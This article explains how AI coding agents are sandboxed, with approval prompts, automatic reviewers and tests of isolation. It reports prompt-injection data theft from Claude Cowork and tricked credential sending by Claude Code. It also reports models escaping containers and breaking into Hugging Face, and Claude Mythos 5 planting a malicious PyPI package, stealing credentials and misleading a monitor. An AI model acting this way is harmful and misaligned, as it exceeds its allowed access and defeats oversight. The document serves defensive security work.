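A virtual machine simulates a whole computer, with its own kernel. Malware that takes over that kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation, to escape. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, leave out most of the simulated hardware, so they start faster and expose less code to attack.

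| Type | What the confined program shares with the host | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and whatever files the rules allow | Claude Code and Codex on a developer's computer |
| Container | The kernel, and any shared folders | OpenHands, an open-source coding agent |
| gVisor container | A small part of the kernel, and any shared folders | Code that Claude runs in Anthropic's chat app |
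| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and hardware, and any shared folders | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work |

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) lists the risks that remain even with containers and virtual machines as unknown flaws in the kernel or hypervisor, and misconfiguration.

Developers often choose a sandbox for convenience. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, explains why the code editor Cursor uses Seatbelt on Macs, although Apple deprecated it in 2016. Containers would have run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. The insurer, however, can run each generated program in a small virtual machine, because these programs only add up repair costs on its own server.

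Some agents don't use a sandbox unless the user switches it on. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex had substantial isolation built in, while Claude Code's was optional. Zed, a code editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default.

### File and network limits

A coding agent's sandbox typically lets it write only inside the project folder, but some files there need protection too. Codex and Zed stop the agent from changing the folder where Git keeps its settings and scripts, because those scripts can later run outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork has a mode that lets the agent read and write files in a shared folder but not delete them.

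Codex turns off network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If a user turns it on, Codex can restrict connections to a list of approved domains. Claude Code sends its connections through a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each destination.

File and network limits depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. Suppose the program that totals repair costs can't use the network but can write anywhere on the server. It could alter the script that emails the insurer's nightly reports, and that script runs outside the sandbox with network access. If the program could instead write only to its own folder but contact any address, it could send out every file it can read and download more malware.

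An approved destination can also receive stolen data. An outside researcher told Anthropic about an attack in which hidden instructions in a file made Claude Cowork upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that approving a domain grants access to everything it offers. Anthropic's proxy now also checks that each request to the company's servers belongs to the current session.

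The insurer's weather service raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A malicious program that can contact the service could send it a customer's bank details in the postcode field. The insurer can avoid this by having its own code build the request and check that the field contains a postcode, so that generated programs need no network access.

Anthropic reports that the proxy it wrote itself failed, while the standard components it used, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, did not. This is one company's experience, but it's a good reason to review custom components carefully.

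### Credentials and temporary environments

Malware in a sandbox can't steal credentials that are kept outside it. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, it gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, then adds the real GitHub credential. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work.

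Google's Gemini CLI instead removes environment variables (settings a program inherits when it starts) whose names or values look like credentials. This is weaker, since it might miss a password stored under an unusual name.

For the claims assistant, a separate program could hold the policy database's password and issue a token that opens one customer's policy for an hour. A malicious skill could still steal that customer's details, but it couldn't copy the whole database.

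The model's own judgement is a poor substitute for sandboxes and network limits. In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like a routine task but included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so they didn't look like an injection. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections would have prevented this.

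Temporary environments limit how long an attack lasts. Code in Anthropic's chat app runs in a container whose files last for one session. Malware that set up scheduled tasks there, as MopsStealer did on its victims' computers, would lose them when the session ended. But anything the application keeps can continue an attack in later sessions. Anthropic warns that instructions injected into an agent's saved memory load again each time the agent starts. The insurer should keep only the total from each cost program, check that it is a number, and delete everything else.

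Isolation can also hinder defenders. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Many agents ask a person to approve any action that goes beyond the sandbox, or every command if there is no sandbox. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97% in August. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

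An experiment described in the August post gives better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with its own product. Still, the bias would have to be very large for manual approval to be a reliable control.

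Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the consequences clear (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

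People may pay more attention when they get fewer, more meaningful requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflected preferences rather than danger. Still, at the insurer, a claims handler who reviews one proposed settlement is likely to do better than one who approves 40 commands.

Sandboxes reduce approval prompts because the agent can work freely inside them. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts in its internal use of Claude Code, and Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often. Neither figure measures how many attacks the sandboxes blocked.

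### Automatic reviewers

Codex and Claude Code can now send risky requests to a second model instead of a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe what happened to a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went outside it, and the reviewing model approved 713 of them.
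- Of the seven that it refused, Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about three.

Sessions stopped for human input about 200 times less often than with manual approval. On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the agent's task and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code or send data out. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers.

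These results are far better than people achieved, but an attacker can try more than once. If a reviewer had an 11% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, at least one of ten attempts would get through 69% of the time. Apollo Research also tested Anthropic's reviewer with attacks designed to defeat it. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Codex's reviewer examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would never see malware altering a file in the project folder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes the related point that automatically approving everything inside a sandbox works only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

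### Independent tests of sandboxes

*ParseGap* (2026) tested how Codex's sandbox works together with its permission rules. The read-only sandbox alone prevented lasting file changes in all 116 cases from three test sets. When the researchers added rules that approve certain commands in advance, the sandbox no longer applied in 61 of those cases. They withheld the details pending disclosure and don't report a fix.

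Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", a rule that allows almost anything. Claude Code now ignores rules that broad in its automatic mode. An insurer that uses either agent should check its list of approved commands as carefully as the sandbox settings.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested 66 harmful actions against a real sandbox. Five had some effect, but only one (1.5%) crossed the boundary, by deleting a decoy file outside the permitted folder. The sandbox gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. The researchers' model of the sandbox had not predicted this failure, which they found only by running the real software.

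Containers did worse against capable AI attackers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) placed models in deliberately weakened containers, inside virtual machines that would hold any model that escaped. The strongest models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes and sometimes through kernel flaws that were harder to exploit. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) points out that this kind of test measures an agent's skill at exploiting an existing weakness, not how many weaknesses a sandbox has. The results are therefore stronger evidence against careless configuration than against containers in general.

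A sandbox can also fail after its owner has tested it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep a cybersecurity test off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI has since moved untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and added network controls, so that one compromised service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It also continuously simulates attacks on these boundaries and monitors the models' reasoning during such tests.

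### Verifying that isolation is on

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, so the models had no barrier to break.

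The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which had to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. It published a malicious package on PyPI under a name that the company's documents told staff to install. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

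One of those 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get into the company's database. A machine that runs suspected malware therefore needs the same containment as the application it protects, with no real credentials and no open connection to the internet.

Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection until late July, although one incident dated from January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed that incident. The company later searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. Searching logs can reveal a missing barrier, but here it did so only after the damage was done.

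In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and biased in how they read the evidence. Mythos 5 kept stating that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Its reasoning would also have misled one of the company's new monitoring systems, which accepted that claim. Blocking the connection would have worked whatever the model believed, and Anthropic thinks the intended isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

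Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence. It now asks testing partners to:

- Verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation.
- Allow a connection only to the model's own service, and keep the access keys outside the sandbox.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
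- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside the agreed scope.

The insurer can apply the same idea at much lower cost. Each time a sandbox starts, a small test program inside it can try to contact an outside address, read a decoy file, and change or delete another. If any attempt succeeds, the application should refuse to run anything else there. It should also save the result, because a settings file shows only the intended restrictions. *AI Sandboxes* likewise requires anyone who says a system is contained to have a record that the control was active during the run.

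### Harm within the permissions

Even a perfectly configured sandbox would not have stopped postmark-mcp, the email tool that secretly copied every message to its developer. The tool needed no files from the host and left nothing on it, and the user had to allow its connection to Postmark for it to send email. Keeping the Postmark key in a separate proxy would not have helped, because the requests were valid. An approval prompt would not have shown the hidden recipient, because the tool added it after the user approved the call.

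Users can give more precise permissions if the software makes it easy. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that lets people attach a lasting limit to an approval, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Participants granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time, about 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. But a limit that checks the model's request would also have missed the hidden recipient.

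The recipient check has to come after the email tool has finished with the message. The insurer could send all of the assistant's email through its own mail server, which would compare every recipient, including blind copies, with the addresses recorded for that claim. This would block the extra copy that postmark-mcp adds. It only works if the email tool has no key to any other mail service, which it could use to bypass the check.

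A daily cap on messages to each customer would reduce the damage from whatever the recipient check missed.

Neither limit restricts the content of a message sent to the right person. A malicious email tool could still send the genuine customer an email with a changed settlement figure, or with a criminal's phone number in place of the insurer's. To catch this, the mail server would have to compare the finished email with the approved settlement and the insurer's real contact details, both taken from a source that the email tool can't change.
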